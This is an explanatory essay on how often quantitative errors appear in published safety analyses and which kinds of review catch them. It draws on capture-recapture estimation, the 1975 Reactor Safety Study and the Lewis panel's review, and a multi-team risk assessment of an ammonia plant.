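# How often quantitative errors appear in published safety analyses, and which kinds of review catch them

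## What counts as a quantitative error and how error rates are measured

A safety analysis is a partly quantitative assessment of how dangerous a system, product or policy is. Governments and companies use these analyses when they license nuclear reactors, choose sites for chemical plants, approve drugs, respond to epidemics and release AI models. People make mistakes when they copy the data, write the formulas and do the calculations. There is little direct evidence on how often these mistakes are published or what kind of checking finds them. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) wrote that there were no reliable statistics on calculation errors in risk assessments, or even in scientific papers generally.

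A safety analysis can be as simple as a water company's short note on how many customers would fall ill if chlorine dosing stopped for a day. A safety case is a more formal, structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, describes it as documenting the evidence and argument that a system is safe to operate. For example, a railway that wants to run trains without drivers might claim that the trains will stop for obstacles, divide that claim into smaller ones about sensors and brakes, and attach test results to each.

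A probabilistic risk assessment uses the failure rates of parts and people to calculate how often accidents will happen and how bad they will be. Many engineers call it quantitative risk assessment. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Paté-Cornell says that a quantitative assessment ends in a probability or the chances of various losses, while a qualitative one ends in a judgment of how serious a risk is. Suppose a chemical reactor loses its main cooling once in ten years, and two standby pumps each fail to start once in a hundred attempts. The reactor overheats only if both pumps fail. The analyst multiplies 0.1 by 0.01 by 0.01 and gets 0.00001 a year, or one overheating in 100,000 years.

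### Five kinds of error

A quantitative error is a number, formula, data entry or line of code that is wrong according to the analysis's own stated method. The reactor calculation, which has only three inputs, can go wrong in five ways.

The analyst may multiply wrongly and write one overheating in a million years, which is an arithmetic error. If the pump maker's data sheet gives a failure rate of 0.01 and the analyst types 0.001, that is a transcription error, and the answer falls to one in ten million years although every later step is right. If a spreadsheet does the multiplying, a formula may point to the wrong row and use 0.1 where it needs a pump's 0.01, and the answer becomes one in 10,000 years. Unlike a mistake made by hand, an error in code or a formula recurs every time somebody runs the file with new data. It can also have no effect until particular data trigger it. Ord and colleagues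 mention a search routine in the standard Java libraries whose bug was found only after nine years, because it appeared only on very large lists.

A probabilistic error is a mistake about how chances combine. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 is correct only if the pumps fail independently. Suppose instead that half of each pump's failures come from a power supply that both pumps share. The supply then fails once in 200 attempts and takes both pumps with it, and the reactor overheats about once in 2,000 years, fifty times as often as the analyst calculated. Nothing in the sums looks wrong. Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, who drew on their own experience of reviewing risk assessments, call mistreated dependence the most common flaw they see in probability calculations. Their record is a mechanical containment system with a calculated failure probability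 of $10^{-72}$. The analysts had assumed that twelve restraining bolts would fail independently. (Twelve bolts at one in a million each, multiplied together, give exactly that figure.)

The last kind of error is drawing a conclusion that the number doesn't support. The figure of one in 100,000 years covers only overheating through loss of cooling. If the analyst compares it with a regulator's limit for all accidents at the plant, the conclusion does not follow even if the number is correct, because the number excludes fires, floods and operator error. Rae and colleagues report that assessments often leave out whole categories such as software, human error or maintenance, and then present the likelihood of accidents from some causes as the likelihood from all of them.

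Rae and colleagues sort flaws into levels by how much damage they do. They rank a conclusion that does not match the body of the report as worse than an incorrect calculation or a false assumption of independence. This ranking is their judgment, and they call the scheme a hypothesis. The ranking seems right for small arithmetic errors but less so for false assumptions of independence, which can change an answer by many powers of ten.

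All five kinds of error differ from a disputed assumption. An analyst may take the pump failure rate from the plant's own short records or from a large industry-wide database, and competent people will disagree about which is better. Rae and colleagues reserve the word "controversial" for points like this, where existing data cannot settle who is right. Some topics can involve either an error or a disputed assumption. Multiplying two pumps' failure probabilities as if they were independent is an error if the plant's drawings show a shared power supply, but it rests on a debatable assumption if nobody knows whether the pumps have a hidden weakness in common.

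Under this definition, an outsider can show that a number is wrong only if the authors stated the method behind it. Rae and colleagues put missing documentation on their lowest level because nobody can recognise the deeper problems until someone supplies the documentation. An analysis with few known errors may therefore be careful, or it may be too poorly documented to check.

### Per number, per document, per conclusion

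Ord and colleagues lacked statistics on errors in risk assessments, so they used error rates from other fields. In hospital studies, roughly 1–2% of drug administrations involved a dose error. In a random sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and transcription. Audits of working spreadsheets found errors in about 88% of them. The spreadsheet and dose rates are not directly comparable, because a spreadsheet may hold thousands of numbers and a dose is only one.

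A rate per number and a rate per document are linked by a short formula. Let $e$ be the chance that any one entry is wrong and $n$ the number of entries. If errors strike independently, all $n$ entries are right with probability $(1-e)^n$, so the chance of at least one error is

$$1-(1-e)^n.$$

If each of a document's 100 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37, so the document has a 63% chance of containing at least one error. Equally careful staff would have a 10% chance of making at least one error in a document with 10 entries, and a more than 99% chance in one with 500. By the same formula, a paper with ten statistical results, each with the 11% chance of error found in the two journals, would have a 69% chance of containing at least one error.

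Errors tend to occur together, as when someone pastes a whole column one row too low. Suppose the 100 entries are in ten columns of ten, and each column has a 1% chance of being entirely wrong and is otherwise entirely right. The error rate per entry is still 1%, but the chance that the document contains an error drops from 63%, which assumes independent errors, to about 10%. Converting between per-entry and per-document rates therefore requires knowing something about how the errors arose, and published rates seldom come with that information.

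Neither rate measures whether the errors mattered. A material error is one whose correction changes the conclusion, or the decision that rests on it. If, for illustration, one error in fifty is material in the earlier example of documents with 100 independent entries, correcting the errors would overturn the conclusions of about 2% of the documents. The same set of documents then has an error rate of 1%, 63% or 2%, depending on whether the denominator is numbers, documents or conclusions. Someone who has to act on the analysis mostly needs the last of these rates, which is also the hardest to measure because somebody has to correct each error and redo the analysis.

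### Errors found and errors present

Any published count covers only the errors that somebody noticed. Rae and colleagues examined nine peer reviews of real risk assessments and recorded which flaws the reviewers had reported. Two of the nine reviews reported incorrect calculations, and four reported conclusions that did not match the report. In the seven assessments with no reported calculation errors, the arithmetic may have been correct, or the reviewers may not have redone it. Rae and colleagues also note that there may be errors that peer review cannot detect, or that these nine reviews happened to miss.

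One way to estimate how many errors reviewers missed is to have two of them work separately and compare their lists. Biologists call this method capture-recapture. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces it to Petersen's count of fish in a Danish fjord in 1896 and Lincoln's count of waterfowl in 1930. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) reports that software engineers have used it since 1992 in inspections, where several people read a document or program to find defects. The mathematician George Pólya proposed the same calculation for proofreaders in 1975.

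Say that Ana finds 10 errors in a safety analysis, Ben finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. Ana caught 4 of Ben's 8, so her detection rate, meaning the share of the errors present that a review finds, looks like one half. If 10 errors are half of the total, there are 20. The calculation from Ben's side agrees: he caught 4 of Ana's 10, or 40%, and 8 is 40% of 20. In general, with $a$ and $b$ errors found and $c$ in common,

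$$N \approx \frac{ab}{c} = \frac{10 \times 8}{4} = 20.$$

Together they found 10 + 8 − 4 = 14 different errors, which leaves about 6 that neither of them saw.

The estimate assumes that the reviewers err independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. Suppose Ana and Ben trained under the same teacher and look in the same places, so their lists share 7 errors instead of 4. The estimate falls to about 11, and they seem to have found almost all of the errors. If they instead divide the chapters between them, the overlap may shrink to 1, and the estimate rises to 80. Unequal difficulty is harder to notice because it may not change the counts. If the document also contains 20 subtle errors that neither reviewer could spot, Ana and Ben still find 10 and 8 errors, with 4 in common, and the estimate is still 20 although the true number is 40. Webster and Kemp warn of this case, in which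 both searchers overestimate how thorough they have been.

Even when both assumptions hold, the estimate can be far off if there are few errors. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, proved that Pólya's formula comes close to the truth with high probability when the reviewers are independent and the errors are many. With detection rates of 50% and 40%, though, the proof needs about 8,000 errors to guarantee that the estimate is within 50% of the true number 95% of the time, and it guarantees nothing for 20 errors. The bound is loose, so the formula will usually do better. Webster and Kemp derive more practical formulas by assigning a probability distribution to the unknown total. For Ana and Ben, these give about 9 missed errors instead of 6, with a standard deviation of about 8.5. Ana and Ben therefore probably missed several errors, and could easily have missed 15 or more.

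Tests on documents with known defects also found that capture-recapture tends to underestimate the number of defects. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested several versions of the method on software requirements that professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had inspected, using every possible combination of inspectors. The estimates were usually too low, and no version was accurate enough to use with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the best versions, which allow for some defects being harder to find than others, had a median error of 5% to 16%. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also found that the method underestimates because real inspections do not fully meet its assumptions.

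False alarms have the opposite effect, making the estimate too high. If two of Ana's ten "errors", neither of them on Ben's list, turn out to be correct, the counts become 8, 8 and 4 and the estimate drops from 20 to 16. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, 2026) measured this effect in the code of a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, using a text search as one reviewer and a complete index as the other. About 82% of the search's matches were genuine, so the estimate was too high by a factor of 1.22 (1 divided by 0.82). Anyone who uses the method on a safety analysis should therefore confirm which reported errors are real before counting them.

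### When the argument itself may be wrong

Some errors will survive every review that takes place before the decision. Ord and colleagues ask what a reader should then make of a very small calculated risk. Their answer begins from the observation that an expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe has really calculated it on the condition that the argument is sound. Write $X$ for the catastrophe and $A$ for the argument being sound. The probability a reader needs is

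$$P(X) = P(X|A)\,P(A) + P(X|\text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A).$$

The report gives only $P(X|A)$. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, $10^{-9}$. The argument looks solid, so the reader puts the chance of a serious flaw at only one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw at one in a thousand too. The sound-argument term stays at almost exactly $10^{-9}$, and the flawed-argument term is $10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-6}$. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and practically all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. When the calculated risk is moderate, the correction hardly matters. Ord and colleagues give the example of a shift from 10% to 10.001%.

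When an analysis calculates a risk of $10^{-9}$, an undiscovered flaw is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher than that it is lower, because nearly every other possible value is higher. The true risk could just as well be lower if the calculated risk were 40%.

Ord and colleagues support their estimate that one argument in a thousand is flawed in two ways. The first uses retractions, the formal withdrawals of published papers, most of which follow from honest mistakes. In a large database of biomedical articles, the raw retraction rate was about 6 in 100,000. A statistical model by Cokol and others estimated that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if all papers received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals get. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, since many flawed papers are never retracted. The second way considers the parts of an argument, which is sound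 only if its background theory is adequate, its model of the situation is adequate and its calculations are correct. Each can fail separately. For the calculations, they extrapolate from the hospital dosing errors to about one mistake per thousand simple calculations, because they think risk analysts are more reliable than busy ward staff, but not by many orders of magnitude.

Their test case is the safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people feared that the collider might create "strange matter" that could convert the whole Earth into more of it. An influential analysis put the risk below $2 \times 10^{-9}$ per year of operation. The argument takes about $n = 30$ steps. If each step has a chance $e$ of one in 10,000 of containing a mistake, the chance that at least one is wrong is $1-(1-e)^n$, or 0.3%, which is more than a million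 times the calculated risk. A critic did find misstated probabilities in different versions of the paper. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival so far is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction.

When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument, their new bound was below $10^{-12}$ a year, lower than the old one. Experts had missed the flaw for years, which supports a fairly high $P(\text{not }A)$. But the flaw was not material, and if most flaws are like that, $P(X|\text{not }A)$ may be very small. Retractions have a related weakness as a measure of error, because showing that a paper should not stand does not show that its conclusion was false.

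That second probability is the weakest part of the argument. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what value to give it, and the total risk is almost proportional to it. If the other numbers stay fixed and the risk given a flaw is one in ten, the total is one in 10,000. If the risk given a flaw is one in a million, the total is two in a billion, hardly different from the original report's figure. A sceptic can fairly say that the thousandfold increase rests on a guess. *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, makes a similar complaint in a passage that is not about Ord and colleagues. It argues that people defending an implausible claim should offer extensive argument, not "manufactured probabilities".

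The usual defence of such guesses is that nothing better is available. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with those of the engineers before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, argues that risk managers always work with imprecise and contested probabilities, and that they cannot wait for better ones because doing nothing is also a choice. This justifies making a guess, but not trusting a particular one. Ord and colleagues make a stronger argument by working backwards from an acceptable risk. For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, they suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the risk of disaster if the argument is flawed must then be below 0.15%, and they say that anyone who relies on the safety report owes a reason for believing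 that it is. Used this way, the formula requires no guess about that risk and shows what else must be true before a decision can rest on the report's small probability.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a physicist's spoken estimate that the probability of a black-hole disaster at the same collider is less than $10^{-40}$. If there is any realistic chance that the reasoning is flawed, an estimate of $10^{-20}$ would lead to practically the same overall probability.

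A second argument that reaches the same conclusion by another route can help more. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the worked example, the total falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues therefore recommend that other people replicate the calculations and that separate models estimate the same risk. Teams that share a data set or a textbook gain less from this, because an error in the shared source can affect both arguments.

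## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study and nuclear peer review

By 1975 about 50 commercial nuclear reactors were running in the United States, and none had released much radioactivity in an accident. Engineers had no such accidents to count, so they had to calculate the risk. The Atomic Energy Commission began a study in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published it. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, took 60 people, three years and about four million dollars. The NRC now describes it as the first full-scope probabilistic risk assessment. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that Stephen Hanauer, a government reactor expert, backed the project but wondered whether to dare attempt it "till we really know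 how".

The study relied on two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of a system and works backwards to the broken parts, operator mistakes and maintenance errors that could cause it. The fault trees supply the probabilities for the branches of the event trees. In the earlier example of a reactor with two standby pumps, the event tree's two steps are the loss of main cooling (0.1 a year) and the failure of standby cooling. A fault tree for the second step multiplies the two pumps' failure rates to get 0.0001.

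Rasmussen's team examined thousands of such paths and added up the frequencies of the important ones that ended in melted fuel, because only melted fuel could release large amounts of radioactivity. The total was one core melt per 20,000 years of running a reactor, or one every 200 years for the 100 reactors the team expected by about 1980. To estimate deaths, the team combined the possible releases with weather records and census data in 140,000 ways. It estimated that the 100 reactors together would have an accident that killed 1,000 or more people once in a million years, about as often as a meteorite would kill 1,000 people in an American city.

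In its headline comparison, the study's Executive Summary stated that fires, air crashes, dam failures and other non-nuclear accidents were about 10,000 times more likely than reactor accidents to kill large numbers of people. It put the uncertainty in the reactor probabilities at a factor of five in either direction. A footnote explained that the comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident. Elsewhere, the summary estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million yearly chance at a given reactor would cause 170 extra cancers a year, or roughly 5,000 if that rate lasted for 30 years. The headline graphs showed fewer than ten deaths for an accident of the same likelihood.

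### The square-root bounding method

The team knew that reactor parts often do not fail independently. A fire, an earthquake or a maintenance mistake can disable several at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The team had little data on how often this happens. In some places it therefore calculated a low probability by assuming the failures were independent and a high one by assuming they were closely linked, then used a value between the two.

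Suppose that two parts each fail once in 1,000 attempts. If they are independent, both fail together with probability $10^{-6}$. If neither ever fails without the other, the probability is $10^{-3}$. The study's "square-root bounding model" takes the geometric mean of the two bounds, which is the square root of their product:

$$\sqrt{10^{-6}\times 10^{-3}} \approx 3\times 10^{-5}.$$

In 1977 the NRC appointed a panel under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, to re-examine the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found no justification for this method. They accepted in principle averaging over several models, each weighted by the chance that it is right, as in Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments. But this requires a complete set of models that do not overlap and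 a reasoned weight for each, and the study had only two extreme models and no weights. Its geometric mean is the middle of the range only under two assumptions, neither of which the panel saw reason to believe: that the true value follows a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten), and that the two bounds lie equally far from the centre.

In the two-part example, the method's answer of $3\times10^{-5}$ is what a reader would get by giving full dependence a 3% chance of being right and independence 97%, but nothing in the method justifies the 3%. This implicit weight also depends on how reliable the parts are. If each part failed only once in 100,000 attempts, the weight on full dependence would fall to 0.3%, although making parts more reliable does not make them less likely to share a power supply.

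Even if the log-normal assumption were correct, the geometric mean would be the median of the distribution, and the mean would be higher. If the bounds mark the 5th and 95th percentiles, the mean is about $3\times10^{-4}$, nine times the geometric mean. Some readers mistook the study's medians for means and concluded that it predicted fewer failures than it did. Lewis and colleagues considered that mostly a fault of presentation.

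Their main example of the method was the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail in a boiling-water reactor. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts, so the lower bound, which treats the failures as independent, is $10^{-12}$. For the upper bound, the team assumed that when one rod fails, all three fail 1% of the time, which gives $10^{-6}$. The geometric mean of the two bounds is $10^{-9}$. Their ordinary average is about $5\times10^{-7}$, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind", and that the lower bound was too low to have any bearing on the real probability.

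The effect on the final result was much smaller. NRC staff later used operating records to estimate the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down. In 659 reactor-years there had been one case of a disabled shutdown system, in Germany, or about 0.0015 a year. With monthly tests, such a defect would last two weeks on average, so the chance that the system is broken when an operator needs it is about 0.0015 × 2/52, or $6\times10^{-5}$. That is four to five times the study's estimate, which was therefore around $10^{-5}$ and probably came mostly from steps other than the three-rod calculation. The difference still mattered because disturbances that require a shutdown were the largest source of risk the study found in boiling-water reactors.

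Analysts later developed several methods for estimating common-cause failures from plants' failure records. Kelly and Hemphill compared some of them on simulated data and found that one worked best for very rare joint failures, although its estimates can be too low when real failures do not fit its assumptions.

### What the Lewis panel found

The NRC formed the panel after Congressman Morris Udall complained that the Executive Summary was misleading. Its seven members included past critics of the study, past defenders and people new to it. The panel judged the study severely, even though it was not entirely separate from the people who had produced it. Saul Levine, who had run the study from day to day and was by then the NRC's director of research, recruited Lewis and helped him redraft the charter and propose the members.

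Some errors made reactors look safer than they should have. Critics had worried that a melted core would contaminate groundwater. In response, the Reactor Safety Study stated that strontium-90 in a river flowing at 13,000 cubic feet per second would stay well below the legal limit. But the study's own graph showed a release of more than 100 curies a day. Such a river carries about 32 billion litres a day, so each litre would hold about 3 billionths of a curie, ten times the limit of 0.3 billionths. This is the plainest quantitative error in the study, since anyone with the report and a calculator could have found it.

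The study also concluded that earthquakes add little to the risk, reasoning that at least two safety systems would have to fail. The team left out a factor for the number of possible pairs, which would be 45 for ten systems. It also used the square-root method for the chance that both systems in a pair fail, although an earthquake shakes the whole plant at once. Lewis and colleagues did not redo the calculation, but they no longer accepted that the earthquake risk was negligible.

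Another error made reactors look more dangerous. The team sorted radioactive releases into categories and "smoothed" the results by adding 10% of the probability of neighbouring categories to each category. An unlikely category next to a likely one could get almost all of its probability from its neighbour. The panel called this "plain wrong", though small in effect, and said it would have caused an outcry if it had lowered the estimated risk.

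The Reactor Safety Study's treatment of the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama is harder to classify. The study calculated a one-in-300 chance that the fire would have melted the core. Part of that calculation concerned four relief valves, which had failed after five and a half hours. The study treated the time of failure as random with an average of five and a half hours, which made it 63% likely that the valves would have failed sooner. In fact, they failed because heavy use had emptied a shared tank of compressed air. Lewis and colleagues observed that, by the same reasoning, a car that has gone 250 miles on a full tank has a 15% chance of going 500 on the next one. They declined to say whether one in 300 was too high or too low.

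Other criticisms concerned disputed assumptions. The study assumed that radiation adds a fixed number of cancers to a population. If it instead multiplies the existing cancer rate, the cancer estimate rises by a factor of 1.5 to 4, depending on how long the effect lasts. The panel, which had no biologists, did not choose between the two assumptions. Other choices tended to raise the risk estimate. The study gave plant staff little credit for improvising in an emergency, which is what had saved Browns Ferry, and it often used the cautious values that regulators prefer.

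Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the core-melt probability was too high or too low, because some errors and assumptions raised it and others lowered it. They were certain that a factor of five understated the uncertainty, but they had no better figure. In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty.

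The report was also very hard to check. It was nearly a foot thick, with eleven appendices, no index and no continuous page numbers. Thirty pages on common-cause failures appeared twice, and another part of the report referred readers to both copies without saying they were identical. Lewis and colleagues had each tried to follow a subject through the report and found it extremely difficult. They considered this a major failing because other engineers had to be able to trace the results in order to trust them.

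The panel still called the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more. The study's ranking of accidents was useful even though its overall risk estimate was unreliable. Its event trees had shown which accidents mattered most, including small leaks, routine disturbances and human error, and the panel complained that the NRC's priorities did not yet reflect this. The study had also identified a check-valve problem as the largest contributor to core melts in pressurised-water reactors, and the affected plants had already dealt with it. About six months after the panel reported, a small leak and operator mistakes led to a partial core melt at Three Mile Island (TMI) in Pennsylvania. *Failing the Grade* (Lochbaum, 2000) quotes an NRC official, Robert Bernero, as saying in 1983 that the practical uses of risk assessment "had anticipated a TMI-type event".

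### What earlier reviewers had caught

Many of the faults were already known by 1978. The Reactor Safety Study had been circulated in draft in 1974 and drew about 90 letters, which ran to more than 1,800 pages. Lewis and colleagues quote a reviewer whose company counted 45 deficiencies in the draft and found 34 of them still in the final version. The accompanying breakdown lists 14 adequate answers and four adequate revisions, which would leave 27 deficiencies, not 34. On either count, more than half remained. Several reviewers had also asked for "fatalities" to be changed to "early fatalities" in the graphs, but the change was not made.

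The electricity industry's research body, EPRI, compared its own reviews from 1975 with the panel's and concluded that its own had covered essentially the same issues in greater detail. In a later project report, EPRI said the panel had found little that was new. EPRI and the panel disagreed about failures to shut down and about the direction of the overall error. In its comparison, EPRI estimated that the study's average result was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too narrow. At the study's rate, 500 reactor-years would produce 0.025 core melts on average, and at a rate 12 times lower, only 0.002. The single partial melt at Three Mile Island cannot establish a rate, but it makes EPRI's correction hard to believe if that correction applies to core melts.

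Reviewers of the draft also missed problems or had no chance to see them. The authors introduced the strontium error in an appendix they added to the final version to answer comments. Few people commented on the treatment of human error, though much of the result depended on it. Lewis and colleagues explain that few organisations could afford to check so large a study and that much of the country's expertise belonged to the reactor industry. Technical comments got lost among political ones, and some NRC staff had developed what Lewis and colleagues called a "siege mentality".

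In 1975 the NRC called the study "soundly based and impressive". In January 1979 its chairman sent Congress a statement that withdrew any endorsement of the Executive Summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC no longer considered the estimate of overall reactor risk reliable. It told its staff not to use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any decision, and to look for past decisions that had relied on them. It still supported wider use of the method, especially for comparing designs and accident types.

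The NRC did not publish a corrected total with this statement. The errors were material as a group because they led the agency to stop relying on the number, but nobody showed that correcting any one of them would have changed the headline comparison. A tenfold rise in the probability of early deaths would have ranked reactors above meteorites as a risk, but still far below fires, explosions and air crashes.

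### Graded findings and closure

The NRC asked for a peer review of the study's successor, which reassessed five plants and came out in a second draft in 1989. It said it wanted the review because the new results would play a significant role in its policy on severe accidents. In 1988 it had also told every plant owner to look for weaknesses that could lead to an accident, and all of them chose to use a probabilistic risk assessment.

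The NRC set no minimum standard for these assessments, according to Lochbaum, an engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, which is critical of the industry's safety record. He compared plants of nearly identical design, a less expensive substitute for having separate teams analyse one plant. In the assessments, some events were 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at the Callaway plant in Missouri than at its twin, Wolf Creek in Kansas. In Tennessee, the Watts Bar plant first appeared 13 times more likely to have an accident than Sequoyah, which has the same design and owner. After some recalculation, the ratio fell to two. Real differences between sites can explain part of such a gap, but most of this one probably came from the analysis.

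The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a standard for plant risk assessments in 2002 and later merged it with the American Nuclear Society's work to form the ASME/ANS standard. It sets detailed requirements for each element of an assessment, such as initiating events, human reliability and data. For important common-cause failures, analysts must use a recognised method with suitable data, which would rule out taking the geometric mean of two extreme guesses.

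Reviewers from other plants and consulting firms, who took no part in the assessment, compare it with these requirements and cite the relevant requirement for each problem they report. In the industry's scheme of about 2000, they graded problems from A to D. The owner had to fix grade A problems before anyone could rely on the assessment, and grade D was for editorial points. The later scheme separates "findings", which the owner needs to resolve for the assessment to be technically adequate, from "suggestions", which are optional.

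Since 2017 the NRC has accepted a procedure for closing peer-review findings. The owner corrects the model and documents the change. Independent reviewers, who worked on neither the original assessment nor the correction, then decide whether each finding is closed. If the correction brings in a new method, that part of the assessment needs a new peer review. In 1975, by contrast, the study's authors decided for themselves whether they had answered their critics, and many valid comments were not pursued.

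Plant owners list peer review findings in their licence applications to the NRC, but often only the ones that are still open, so the lists are a poor guide to how many findings a typical plant receives. They also mix missing documentation with wrong probabilities. They are an even poorer guide to the share of errors that reviewers catch, because reviewers check only a sample of the calculations and usually have the same training as the analysts. An error that is standard practice across the industry could therefore pass every review.

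## Chemical plants whose risks were calculated by several teams

Peer reviewers usually check parts of an analysis. A more expensive test is to have several teams analyse the same plant separately and compare their answers. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre coordinated such an exercise from 1988 to 1990, in which 11 teams assessed a plant that stored ammonia, a toxic gas used to make fertiliser. *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) reports that the results differed greatly, but that the exercise could not trace the differences to their sources in enough detail. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, one team, the consultancy Technica, planned to separate the effect of the software from that of the analyst by running its own program twice, once with the default settings and once with carefully prepared data.

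The follow-up project, ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001 and used a similar ammonia plant. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the results. The seven teams came from consultancies, research institutes, a university and the British safety regulator. The plant had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia, ten pressurised tanks for 100 tonnes each, a pipeline, and places to unload ships and trucks. All the teams received the same documents, made the same two-day visit and saw the answers to each other's questions. To hide the plant's identity, the organisers invented its surroundings and weather and placed more people nearby than really lived there. Each team used its own methods but had to include 11 specified accidents so that the organisers could compare the results.

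### How far apart the answers were

Six teams calculated how often each accident would happen. Their estimates for a pressurised tank bursting ranged from once in two million years to once in 77,000 years, a 26-fold difference. Estimates for the failure of the arm that unloads trucks ranged from once in almost seven million years to once in 270 years, a 25,000-fold difference.

The six teams agreed much better on how the accidents ranked by likelihood. All of them put the bursting of a truck's tank among the least likely. The seventh team counted how many independent things had to go wrong before an accident could happen, instead of calculating probabilities, and so put the same accident among the most likely. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that such a count ignores how reliable each safeguard is.

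The teams also calculated how far from an accident the ammonia would still kill about 1% of people exposed for half an hour. Their answers ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres for a burst pressurised tank, and from 65 metres to 10 kilometres for a ruptured ship's tank.

The final results combined frequencies and consequences. The zone in which a permanent resident would face a yearly risk of death above one in 100,000 had an average radius of 125 metres in one analysis and 1,310 metres in another, a 110-fold difference in area. An accident with a yearly chance of one in 100,000 would kill at least 20 people according to one team and at least 2,000 according to another.

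Whether such differences matter depends on the decision. The Dutch limit allows only ten deaths at that frequency, so every team that calculated the figure would have judged the plant too dangerous for the hypothetical population around it. But a planner who wanted to keep houses out of the zone where a burst tank could kill people would have set the boundary at 570 metres or 3,800 metres, depending on which team did the calculation.

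### Where the differences came from

Overlooked hazards explain little of the spread. The teams' lists of accidents differed in detail, but every team had found the most important ones. Much of the spread in frequencies came from basic facts about the plant that the shared documents had not settled. For the rupture of a ten-inch pipe, one team assumed 100 metres of pipe, in use for 20 of the 8,760 hours in a year, and a rupture rate of $10^{-7}$ per metre per year:

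$$100 \times 10^{-7} \times \frac{20}{8760} \approx 2\times10^{-8}\text{ a year}.$$

Two other teams assumed 800 and 900 metres in constant use. These assumptions alone raise the answer by a factor of more than 3,000.

Lauridsen and colleagues attributed the differences between the teams' estimates to vague accident descriptions and the teams' limited contact with the plant's staff. They had the teams recalculate the frequencies assuming that every pipe was ten metres long, that some of the pipes were used for 8,000 hours a year, and that the numbers of ships and trucks were fixed. The table shows the highest estimate divided by the lowest for six of the accidents.

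| Accident | First round | Same basic inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of ten-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Failure of ship unloading arm | 1,400 | 620 |
| Failure of truck unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Bursting of a pressurised tank | 26 | 33 |
| Bursting of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

The estimates for pipes came much closer together, but the new inputs cannot fully explain this. The team with the highest estimate for the ten-inch pipe had used ten metres and 8,000 hours from the start, yet its figure fell almost 90-fold. In the first round it had attributed most ruptures to external impacts, and it presumably revised that part of its estimate.

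One team analysed the failure of the truck unloading arm in more detail than the data supported. It divided the failure into four causes, such as a truck moving by accident or a faulty connection, but found published data only for mechanical rupture. It had to guess the figures for the other three, and those guesses largely determined its result. Without that team, the estimates would have ranged over a factor of 40.

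In estimating consequences, the teams disagreed about both physics and definitions. When a ship's tank spills ammonia, some dissolves in the water and some evaporates, and the teams' estimates of the share that evaporates ranged from 8% to 60%. For the refrigerated tank, some teams took "catastrophic rupture" to mean that the whole contents escaped into the air at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one assumed that 40% of the roof would break. The teams' models of how the gas spreads differed less because they were all of the same general type.

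### Mistakes and legitimate choices

Lauridsen and colleagues classed most of the differences as "operational" uncertainty, which covers judgement, national habits, experience and limited time. They did not count mistakes, and several causes on their list could be either a mistake or a choice. For instance, teams took different failure rates from the same source, perhaps because they disagreed about which rate fitted the plant or because somebody misread a table. Some teams left out the valves attached to a pipe, which may have been a simplification or an oversight.

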